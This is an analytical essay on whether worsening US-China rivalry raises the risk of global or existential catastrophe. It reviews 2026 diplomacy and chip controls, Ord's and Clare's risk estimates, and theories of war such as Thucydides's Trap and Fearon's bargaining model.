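# Does worsening US-China rivalry raise the risk of global catastrophe?

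## The claim and the state of US-China relations

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and military budgets. Both have nuclear weapons, and most of the world's leading AI developers are based in one country or the other. Since about 2018, the two governments have openly treated each other as rivals. Many people who study threats to humanity as a whole claim that a lasting rise in hostility between the two countries makes a worldwide catastrophe more likely, even if they never go to war.

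The claim rests on three premises:

- Worse relations make a war between the two countries more likely. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and Washington supplies with arms, is the flashpoint that analysts discuss most.
- Worse relations make dangerous technology arrive faster and less safely. The worry here is a technology race, meaning a competition in which being first is valued enough that rivals give up caution for speed. An AI company might skip a month of safety tests because a competitor across the Pacific could launch first.
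- Worse relations block cooperation against dangers that threaten both countries. A government that distrusts its rival may sit on news of a laboratory accident, or refuse to believe the rival's report of one.

One of these premises can be true even if another is false. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons have made a US-China war almost unthinkable can still accept the claim because rivalry could make AI development more dangerous, while someone who expects little from AI can accept it because of the risk of war over Taiwan. But proving one premise does not prove that worsening rivalry raises the risk overall, because hostility may also lower it in other ways, for instance if fear of a strong opponent keeps both sides from attacking.

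The claim is also a comparison. Someone who holds it thinks catastrophe is more likely than it would be in the same world with calmer relations, but may still think it unlikely. The claim is hard to check because nobody can observe that calmer world.

### Basic terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an irreversible loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow would count, even if nobody died while it was being set up. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of the world's people but leaves survivors who could recover. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests and starved a third of the world would count, provided the survivors could rebuild. The difference matters because the evidence for a premise may be decent for global catastrophe but thin for existential catastrophe. Writers in this field call bad relations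 between major states an *existential risk factor*, meaning a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe by making other dangers more likely or worse.

A *great power* is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. Britain was one in 1900, with an empire across the world and a navy to defend it. The United States and China are both great powers today.

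Great powers often face a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If the United States builds interceptors to stop a North Korean missile, for example, Chinese planners have to consider whether those interceptors could also stop Chinese missiles, and they may build more missiles to be sure that some would get through. They want to preserve *nuclear deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A missile submarine hidden at sea deters an attack because the attacker cannot count on destroying it before it can retaliate.

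*Détente* is a deliberate easing of tension between countries that remain rivals. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements limiting nuclear arms while their governments were arming opposite sides in Vietnam. In US-China relations, the word refers mainly to the years 1972 to 1979.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. An example would be a single system far better than the best virologists at virology and the best generals at strategy. American officials now use nearly the same word much more broadly. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump wants all US documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. So the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the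 two governments set up in September 2026 is about AI in general, and the "super intelligence chips" in recent American export rules are the advanced processors that AI companies already use.

### The relationship since 1949

Mao Zedong's Communists founded the People's Republic of China in October 1949, after winning a civil war. The United States still recognised the defeated Nationalists, who had withdrawn to Taiwan, as the government of all China. From late 1950, American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea. Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 ended two decades in which the two countries had been almost completely estranged, and they opened normal diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979.

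Trade then grew for almost forty years. Open rivalry began in about 2018, when Trump's first administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and China responded with its own. In October 2022, Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Early in Trump's second term, the two countries imposed much higher tariffs on each other. Negotiators agreed to reduce them in Geneva in May 2025, and that October Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea.

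Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Xi visited Washington in September, and the two met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

As of 5 December, a fourth meeting was still to come. Trump said that day that Xi would attend the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies, on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, says any extension will probably have to wait until the summit.

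### The dimensions of deterioration

*Deterioration* means a lasting rise in hostility between the United States and China, whether or not it includes war. The claim needs the most defense when applied to deterioration short of war, since hardly anyone doubts that a war between nuclear powers would be dangerous. The weeks of open anger between the two governments after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023 count as deterioration only if the hostility lasted.

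But hostility shows up in trade, military contact, technology controls, diplomacy and rhetoric, and these can move in different directions. In 2022, for example, China broke off several military dialogues in August, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the United States introduced its chip controls in October. Yet trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion that year.

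In the third week of November 2026, for example, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule to close a gap in the chip controls that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries' data centres on the best American chips, which they could not buy. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that data centres using these chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences to ship the chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because buyers there might pass them on.

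The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese report of the meeting says that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it lists no agreement on military decisions (China Military, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

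According to BIS (2026), the chip rule was the work of the Treasury, Bessent's own department, and the National Security Council, so disagreement within the American government does not explain well why the rule coexists with the military understanding. Bessent saw no conflict between the two. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American AI labs had to keep their lead. Biden's administration also combined cooperation with competition. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributed to a year of "grinding diplomacy". Biden's administration extended the chip controls about two weeks later.

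The tightening may also be weak evidence of how hostile Washington felt that week. Reuters linked it to a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after which the administration began closing loopholes. Washington has also eased some controls. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, although Bessent says it has ordered few. Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, counted "the easing of the technology embargo" among Xi's gains from the year's diplomacy.

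Trade relations were calmer than in 2025, though disputes remained. The truce was holding, and at the September summit the two sides reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. But AsiaOne reported that, apart from soybeans, China had made only a fraction of the farm purchases it had promised. Its shipments of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries depend on, were also far below their level before the 2025 tariff fight. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a US senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. The bill shows that not everyone in Washington shares Trump's view of China, and a calm that depends on two leaders getting along could end when either of them leaves office or changes his mind.

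Military contact improved formally in September, when the two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, noted the same month that a White House review was still holding up a package of arms for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. The delay removes a source of friction between Washington and Beijing, but it also makes war more likely if a well-armed Taiwan is what prevents an invasion. Better relations therefore don't necessarily reduce the risk of war.

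Diplomatic contact between the United States and China increased substantially in 2026, but the results were more modest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that before this year the governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. Three summits and a standing dialogue are a large change from that. However, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the September meeting as leaving the hardest questions unresolved, including Taiwan and technology competition. In November the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" they had announced in May, but China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable. Kuo Yu-jen, a China specialist at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, told Reuters that Beijing's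 goal had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Rhetoric is the easiest of the five to change and probably the least informative. In Shenzhen the two presidents held hands and hugged, and Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A day later Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks.

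US-China relations did not deteriorate in every respect in 2026. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) described a "fragile US-China detente", which fits the summits and the tariff truce but fits the contest over AI chips much less well. For the claim about catastrophe, it matters less whether relations worsened overall than which parts of the relationship changed, because each premise depends on different parts. The risk of war depends heavily on Taiwan and on whether commanders can reach each other in a crisis. Cooperation depends most on working channels between officials. The pressure to cut corners on AI comes from each side's belief that the other might develop advanced AI first, and nothing the leaders announced in Shenzhen gave either side much reason to drop that belief.

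## What an existential risk factor is and how large this one might be

Researchers who study the global burden of disease sort ill health by its causes, such as cancer and heart attacks. They also estimate how much ill health would disappear if everyone stopped smoking. This lets them compare the damage done by smoking, which is not itself a disease, with the damage done by cancer. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed this method to ask how much of the total risk would disappear if some background condition changed. His leading example was great-power war.

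### How to measure a risk factor

Hostility between two countries comes in degrees, so any measure of its effect has to compare levels. Let X stand for an existential catastrophe in some period, such as the next hundred years, and let f stand for the level of the factor. Pr(X | f) is then the probability of catastrophe when the factor is at that level. Ord's method compares this probability at the lowest level the factor could reach, at its present level and at the highest. If catastrophe is more likely at the highest level than at the lowest, the factor is a risk factor. The gaps between the levels measure different things:

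- Pr(X | present) − Pr(X | minimum) is the risk that would disappear if the factor went away, which is what the factor contributes today.
- Pr(X | maximum) − Pr(X | present) is the extra risk the world would face if the factor got as bad as it could.
- Pr(X | maximum) − Pr(X | minimum) is the full range, or how much depends on the factor altogether.

For the United States and China, minimum rivalry might look like relations between the United States and Japan today, and maximum rivalry like the worst weeks of the Cold War, or an actual war. The claim about worsening rivalry is about an increase from the present level, though usually not all the way to the maximum. An estimate of how much risk would change if the rivalry vanished doesn't measure the effect of such an increase, because a factor that adds almost nothing today could still add a great deal if it grew.

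An existential *risk* is something that can itself cause an existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. A *risk factor* makes such risks more likely or worse. Great-power war is both, because it could in principle kill everyone, and a war that killed far fewer people could leave the survivors less able to cope with the next disaster. Hostility short of war is only a risk factor, because it doesn't cause such a catastrophe directly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *existential risk factor* defines a *security factor* as something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Ord's examples include peace between great powers, so relations between them can raise or lower the risk depending on how hostile they are.

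Telling a risk factor from a mere correlate is harder. Suppose catastrophe is more likely in a century with a great-power war than in a century picked at random. Then a century with a catastrophe is also more likely than average to have had a great-power war, because both statements amount to Pr(catastrophe and war) > Pr(catastrophe) × Pr(war). *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the same forum, uses this symmetry to argue that there may be no meaningful difference between an existential risk ("x-risk") and a risk factor.

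But the symmetry shows only that probabilities alone can't settle the matter. We also need to know what causes what. Sales of fallout shelters probably go up when nuclear war looks more likely, but banning the shelters would not make anyone safer. So Pr(X | f) has to mean the probability of catastrophe if someone set the factor at level f and changed nothing else, not the probability after learning that the factor is at that level.

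Rapid progress in AI could be dangerous in itself and could also make the US and Chinese governments more afraid of each other. Years of high tension would then be dangerous even if the tension added no risk. Showing that rivalry is a risk factor therefore requires showing that calmer relations, with the same technology, would have been safer.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why it matters whether hostility does its damage through war or without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a US-China war this century, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe if the war happens, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is a weighted average:

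Pr(X) = Pr(war) × Pr(X | war) + Pr(no war) × Pr(X | no war)

That gives 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 2%, or 2.3%. The table shows how the total changes when relations get worse in different ways.

| Case | Chance of war | Catastrophe if war | Catastrophe if no war | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer relations | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Hostility makes war more likely | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| It also makes peacetime more dangerous | 20% | 5% | 3% | 3.4% |
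| It makes war more likely but peacetime safer | 20% | 5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

Doubling the chance of war adds only 0.3 percentage points, because even then there would probably be no war. Raising the peacetime risk from 2% to 3% adds another 0.8 points, so almost three-quarters of the total rise comes from the higher peacetime risk.

In the last row, the total risk is lower than with calmer relations, even though war is twice as likely. With these numbers, hostility would only have to cut the peacetime risk from 2% to about 1.6% to offset the extra danger of war. Someone could therefore accept that competition makes war more likely and still be right that it makes the world safer overall.

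Much depends on how dangerous a war would be compared with a long hostile peace. If a war instead carried a 30% chance of existential catastrophe, doubling the chance of war would add 2.8 percentage points to the risk, and the peacetime effect would be small by comparison.

### Ord's estimate

Ord asked readers to consider how much of their estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if they knew the great powers would not go to war with each other. His own answer was "something like a tenth". He put the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. By his estimates, most of the specific risks in the book contribute less than that.

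Ord offered his numbers as best guesses about orders of magnitude, and this one has little support. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes, quotes the passage and lists it among the claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though it says other work may support them.

Ord's guess is also about war rather than hostility. A century-long cold war in which the great powers never fought would satisfy his condition, however many dangerous weapons they built. His estimate of a tenth may include some correlation, because he asked what would follow from *knowing* that there would be no war. Someone who learned that the great powers would stay at peace might also infer that their governments were unusually competent, and so worry less about pandemics and AI.

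The tenth also overlaps with the shares of the total for AI and pandemics, so it can't simply be added to them. For example, a government losing a war might release an AI system it cannot control, and the system might destroy humanity. Either preventing the war or making the AI safe would have prevented this catastrophe, so it counts towards the shares for both war and AI. Shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100%.

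Ord thought that hostility could be dangerous without a war, though his estimate of a tenth does not measure that danger. He wrote that the *threat* of great-power war drove "the bulk of the existential risk last century", and that even the threat of a breakdown in the international order might be a risk factor, because it could cause discord or panic. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he gave the example of a new Cold War in which one superpower finds it in its interest to emit as much carbon as possible.

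About four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that nuclear risk had gone up. The book had called a great-power war "almost unthinkable" in the 2020s, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers much closer to one. He also described more racing in AI, but between companies, first OpenAI and DeepMind and then some of the largest firms on Earth. Most of those firms are American and would probably still race each other if Washington and Beijing got along.

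### Clare's model

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Stephen Clare, 2022) tried to replace one large guess about the risk with a chain of smaller ones. Clare did most of the work at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and talked to about 20 experts. His totals cover the United States, China, India and Russia together, not a US-China war alone.

He began with the ways rivalry could lead to an existential catastrophe. Tension could make other dangers worse without any fighting. A war could cause the catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or weapons not yet invented. Or humanity could survive the war but end up under a permanent tyranny, or too weak to survive the next disaster. For most of these pathways, he estimated the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplied the probabilities together.

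The estimated risk from several pathways was very small because they require more than one unlikely event. For nuclear weapons to end civilisation, a war would have to go nuclear, the smoke would have to cause a severe nuclear winter (years of cold and failed harvests), and the winter would have to do permanent damage. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that a US-Russia nuclear exchange would cause a severe winter. Clare lowered that to perhaps 5% because scientists dispute the underlying research.

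He gave a 1% chance that a great-power war would lead to a totalitarian takeover of the world, and a 1% chance that such a regime would be secure enough to last forever. His estimate of the chance of permanent tyranny, given a war, was therefore 1 in 10,000. He put the chance that a weakened world would fall to a second disaster about as low, partly because Rodriguez had found that even 800,000 survivors would be quite likely to avoid extinction.

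The pathway through future weapons has two chains, one for a century with a great-power war and one for a century without:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents weapons of this kind | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| Someone uses them, on purpose or by accident | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

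Suppose the chance of invention is 75%. In a century with a war, suppose the chance of use is 50% and the chance that use is catastrophic is 8%, so the whole chain has a 3% chance. In a century without one, suppose those chances are 15% and 4%, which gives 0.45%. Clare thought there was about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100. Weighting the two chains by that figure gives 0.35 × 3% + 0.65 × 0.45%, or about 1.3%. The chances of invention, use and catastrophe are illustrative, but they all lie within Clare's ranges. The result is close to his estimate of 1% to 2% before 2100 for all the pathways he modelled, with more than 99% of that total coming from future weapons.

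Clare calls this the chance of an existential disaster "due to Great Power war", but he also describes it as the total for all the pathways, and one of his chains assumes that no war happens. If the total includes that chain, preventing every great-power war would remove less than the full 1% to 2%. In the illustration, it would reduce the risk by about 0.9 percentage points, from 1.3% to 0.45%.

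Clare also noted that his total matches Ord's, but the match adds little support for either figure, because Clare knew Ord's book and both figures rest on personal judgement.

The most important number in the model is the chance that using these future weapons would be catastrophic. In wartime, it ranges from 0.5% to 25%, and Clare said the model's total tracks the danger from future weapons almost perfectly. Yet he found it hard to imagine what the weapons would be, and compared himself to a researcher in the 1930s who knew about mustard gas and machine guns but could not have foreseen the atomic bomb.

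Clare's case for expecting such weapons is mainly historical. The historian Ian Morris estimated that the West's capacity to make war grew about fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000, though he called the figure a guesstimate. Clare thought the jump might have been a one-off or the start of a faster trend. He also noted that the United States, China and Russia spend about $100 billion a year on military research.

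That supports the idea that someone will invent powerful new weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that those weapons could end humanity's future. Clare himself pointed out that no government would want to use a weapon that harmed everyone alive. He thought a more plausible cause would be an accident, or a military that was losing a war and gambled on an untested weapon.

Clare expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research, but he thought most of them could do so without affecting his main conclusions. That is reasonable for his ranking of the pathways, because his estimate for future weapons is far higher than for the others. But such a change could greatly alter the total, which would fall to between 0.1% and 0.2% if the danger from future weapons were ten times smaller than he thought.

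### What Clare left out

The model doesn't estimate the effects of peacetime tension. Clare discussed them at length but left them out because he was "too uncertain about the dynamics at play" for a model to be useful.

He saw ways tension could make things worse. Hostile governments find it harder to agree on treaties, and leaders who expect a war take bigger risks with new weapons, which they might use by accident. But he also saw ways tension could help. Countries that distrust each other are less likely to copy each other's policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. He suggested that Covid-19 might have been worse if every country had followed a policy like America's. Tension also leads governments to invest in defences, so "a more tense world could be a safer one" if those defences prevent more accidents than the tension causes attacks.

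Clare needed a measure of international tension and used his own estimate of the chance of war, so his model leaves out hostility that doesn't make war more likely. A US-China technology race could lead to a disaster while the two countries were at peace, adding to the real risk without changing Clare's measure of tension. His chain for a century without a war does allow for accidents with new weapons, but its probabilities stay the same whether relations are friendly or bitter, as if the 2% in the worked example were fixed.

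This effect matters most to the claim that rivalry is dangerous even without a war. The best-known attempt to quantify great-power conflict as a risk factor omits it, so that estimate is evidence neither for nor against that part of the claim. Clare left the effect out because, after months of reading and interviews, he was unsure how large it was, or even whether it was good or bad.

Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They told him it had no feedback loops, even though a new weapon can change how tense relations are, which in turn changes what governments build next. They also complained that it left out many important actors, such as rogue states that can build weapons of mass destruction and countries whose regional quarrels can draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did before the First World War. Clare accepted that the model was incomplete.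 He had left those actors out mainly for practical reasons, but he also thought most of the risk came from the great powers' direct dealings with each other.

For the United States and China, the model's lack of feedback seems the more serious problem. A quarrel over Taiwan can enter the model through the chance of war, even if Taiwan doesn't appear in it. But if fear speeds up weapons research and the research then causes more fear, the steps in the chain are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities could greatly underestimate the total risk.

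Stefan Schubert, commenting on the post, argued that if most of the risk comes from future technology, the countries that matter are those most likely to develop it, which might include Britain, France or Israel. Russia's present nuclear arsenal would then matter less than Clare's list of great powers suggests, and attention would shift towards the countries where the most advanced research happens, including the United States and China.

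### Later estimates

In *Great power conflict*, a later guide for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance that a war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of this range is the same as in his earlier estimate, but the bottom is 20 times lower.

The two ends come from different methods. For the low end, Clare started with an estimate of about a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and guessed that half of that risk, 0.005%, comes from a major war. He then assumed that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting would each add the same amount, for a total extinction risk of 0.025%.

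For the high end, Clare used a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which implies that each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thought that was too high and settled on 1%. He then doubled both ends of his range because he guessed that wars that changed humanity's path without causing extinction would add roughly as much risk as extinction itself.

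The low end is hard to reconcile with the 2022 model, in which future weapons contributed about 1% or more. In the later calculation they contribute 0.005% to the risk of extinction, roughly 200 times less. Nothing that happened between the two estimates could explain such a gap, which shows how little anyone knows about the risk from future weapons that dominated the first estimate.

Other estimates differ by far more than that. Clare estimates about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, while a reply, *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors*, puts the chance at roughly 1 in 16 trillion a year. Part of the gap arises because the reply would count AI killing everyone as AI risk, not as a risk from great-power war. But if a war set off that catastrophe, leaving it out would understate how dangerous the war was.

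The philosopher William MacAskill went much further than Ord or Clare. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he placed most of the danger to humanity in futures with "a hot or cold war between great powers". Because it covers cold wars, his estimate includes peacetime danger that the others leave out. But a catastrophe during a cold war need not be caused by it, so his statement could be true even if ending the cold war would have made little difference.

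Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines this claim by tracing seven effects of competition, which make war or accidents more likely or spread dangerous technology to more countries. It concludes that most of these effects seem likely to increase the risk of catastrophe, but that their size and, in some cases, their direction are very uncertain.

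In the guide for 80,000 Hours, Clare returned to the question he had left out in 2022. He asked readers to imagine a "tension metre" that measures hostility between great powers, and to consider how much more they would worry about the coming decades if the reading were high. He wrote that the world is "quite a bit more dangerous" when tension is high, but he did not estimate how much. His range of 0.05% to 2% covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly, and he noted that great-power conflict could add to other risks by breaking down international coordination.

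Ord's figures suggest how much that missing number could matter. If the total risk is one in six and great-power war accounts for a tenth of it, the remaining risk is 15%. If hostility raised that remaining risk by a tenth, it would add 1.5 percentage points, nearly as much as Ord attributes to great-power war. If hostility instead lowered it by a tenth, the reduction would offset most of the risk from war.

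## Whether worse relations make a great-power war more likely, and how bad it could be

Worse US-China relations raise the risk of war in their own right only if they make a war over Taiwan more likely than it would be if the two countries had the same dispute but better relations. Clare's estimate of a 35% chance of a serious great-power conflict by 2100 doesn't measure that difference. The war would also have to be far worse than most wars to threaten humanity as a whole.

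### Rising powers and ruling powers

The best-known argument that the United States and China could be heading for war is about their relative power rather than their hostility. In 1958 the political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that great-power war becomes likely when a rising state, unhappy with the international order, catches up with the state that leads that order. Researchers have since tested versions of this *power-transition theory*, usually treating the two states as equal in power once the challenger has 80% of the leader's power.

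Scholars still disagree about who attacks, and when. Organski expected the challenger to attack before it overtook the leader, but his later work with Jacek Kugler found that it attacked afterwards. The political scientist Jack Levy pointed out in *Roundtable XII-2* by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) that a challenger gains by waiting until it is stronger, whereas the leader may attack while it is still ahead. Beijing is the likelier aggressor in Organski's version, but Levy's reasoning suggests it could be Washington.

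Graham Allison of Harvard put forward a simpler version of the idea, which he called "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. France, for example, attacked the Hapsburgs' lands after Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519. Portugal and Spain avoided war by dividing the newly discovered lands in a 1494 treaty, after the pope intervened.

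Twelve of Allison's 16 cases ended in war. If war and peace were equally likely, at least that many wars would occur only about 4% of the time, so the count looks like strong evidence that such rivalries usually end in war. Allison wrote in *The Atlantic* that, judging by history, war was "more likely than not". But in the Aspen Institute's *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, he insisted that war is not inevitable and that he had not meant the case file for statistical analysis. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objected that Allison can't draw a forecast from the numbers and then exempt them from the usual tests.

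Allison's result depends heavily on which cases are included. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project found that it defined war (at least a thousand deaths a year) but did not formally define a rising or a ruling power. Hanania asked why the project counts Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, even though Britain and France were its allies, but not America's replacement of France in Indochina. Steve Chan's *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021) added peaceful transitions that Allison left out. Japan's economy overtook those of Britain, France and Germany without a war, and China's later overtook all four.

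Allison's project lists 14 more candidates on its website, and seven of those ended in war. Adding them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. Hanania counted one war among the seven cases since 1950.

The main problem is that Allison chose states that were already rivals, and a longer list would not fix this. Hanania compared it to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, seeing how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. Without friendly pairs for comparison, the cases can't show how much hostility raises the risk of war.

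The peaceful cases don't settle whether worse relations make war more likely either. Britain avoided war with a rising United States around 1900 partly by giving way on interests it decided weren't vital, which suggests that better relations help. But the United States and the Soviet Union also avoided war, despite being bitter enemies for most of four decades.

Hostility did matter in Organski's theory, because he thought a challenger satisfied with the international order would not fight. But Levy noted that researchers rarely include satisfaction in their tests because they can't agree on how to measure it. Decades of work on power transitions have therefore produced little evidence about whether dissatisfaction makes war more likely, which is the part of the theory closest to the claim about worsening relations.

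Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, blames great-power wars more on alliances than on shifts in power. Athens and Sparta went to war after their allies quarrelled, and the great powers did so in much the same way in 1914. Wan thinks a US-China war has become less likely because Trump has loosened America's alliances and China avoids binding ones. If so, promising to defend another country can raise the risk of war, although a country without such a promise may also be more tempting to attack.

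### War as failed bargaining

Chan also complained that Allison never explains how a change in the balance of power leads anyone to order an attack. Fearon (1995) had already offered an explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He started by asking why governments fight, since war is costly and two governments that could foresee the result should both prefer to agree on something like it without fighting.

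Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each side ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let c(A) and c(B) be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Any split that gives A between p − c(A) and p + c(B) is better for both than fighting.

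Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal. One is that each state has private information about its strength and willingness to fight. If both were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. They can't resolve the disagreement just by talking, because each gains by exaggerating.

American war games show how hard it can be to predict who would win a war over Taiwan. Allison cites a newspaper report that the United States lost all of the Pentagon's last 18 games set in the Taiwan Strait. But China's invasion failed in most of the 24 runs of a public game described in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most official games are secret, and Chinese planners keep secrets too. The US government also deliberately avoids saying whether it would fight for Taiwan.

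Uncertainty about a rival's willingness to fight may matter more than uncertainty about its strength. Leaders often took a rival's tough stand as a sign that it was ready to fight, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which they took it as a sign that their own side was less likely to win.

The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them couldn't be trusted to keep it. Suppose the prize is worth $100 a year, and each side values each year's $100 at 10% less than the previous year's, so holding the prize forever is worth $1,000 today. A declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on. If war costs it $200, fighting now is worth $700 minus $200, or $500.

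The most the declining state's rival can offer is the whole prize this year, worth $100. From next year the rival will be strong enough to demand nearly all of it back, leaving the declining state with about $90 more in today's money. Peace is therefore worth about $190 to the declining state, less than it expects to gain from war, so it attacks. A lasting compromise would be better for both, but the rival can't commit to not using its future strength. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack by the rival.

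With these numbers, attacking stops being worthwhile once war costs the declining state more than $600, and a country could lose far more in a nuclear war than it stood to win.

The dispute over Taiwan is a commitment problem, because neither Beijing nor Taipei can trust the other not to exploit a concession. Dalton Lin's *One China and the Cross-Taiwan Strait Commitment Problem* (2022) explains that Beijing worries Taiwan would use any compromise on the "one China" principle to move towards legal independence. Taipei worries that if it concedes anything on "one China", Beijing will find it easier to force unification, because other countries will object less. Powell (2006) showed that disputes over seemingly indivisible things, such as sovereignty, are also commitment problems rather than a separate cause of war.

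Territorial disputes are harder to settle peacefully when the territory would strengthen the state that gains it, because that state could then demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. Control of Taiwan would give China's navy easier access to the Pacific, so an American president might fear that even a peaceful handover would lead to further demands.

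Hostility can make both of Fearon's problems harder to solve. He measured the losses from war against what each side would gain by winning. Leaders who badly want to beat a rival therefore act as if those losses were smaller, which leaves fewer deals both sides would accept. Hostility also makes it easier to misread a rival. In a January 2024 brief, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warned that distrust, pressure to look tough and poor crisis management could matter more in a Taiwan crisis than the military calculations that get most of the attention.

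But in Fearon's model of the commitment problem, two governments that understand each other's motives perfectly and wish each other no harm can still go to war because power is shifting between them. Friendlier summits would do little to prevent that. The military balance can also change for reasons unrelated to US-China relations. The Toda Peace Institute, for instance, argues that the war with Iran used up American munitions so quickly that Washington can't supply Taiwan with the interceptors and anti-ship missiles it most needs.

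The political scientist Scott Kastner applies Fearon's model to the Taiwan Strait in a book (reviewed in the Taipei Times, 2023). He looks at trade, military power, doubts about America's commitment, and politics in China and Taiwan. *War and Peace in the Taiwan Strait*, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' introduction to an interview with him, describes the effects of these trends as complex and the risk of war as real but easy to exaggerate.

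### The long peace

Great powers have not fought each other directly in a major war since the Korean War ended in 1953, before China had nuclear weapons. People who think this peace is durable point to nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and international institutions. Others think it could be luck.

Very large wars have always been rare, so the long gap since 1945 is weaker evidence than it seems that they have become less likely. If such wars began at random, once every 50 years on average, there would still be about a 20% chance of a gap this long. The gap would have to reach 150 years for that chance to fall below 5%.

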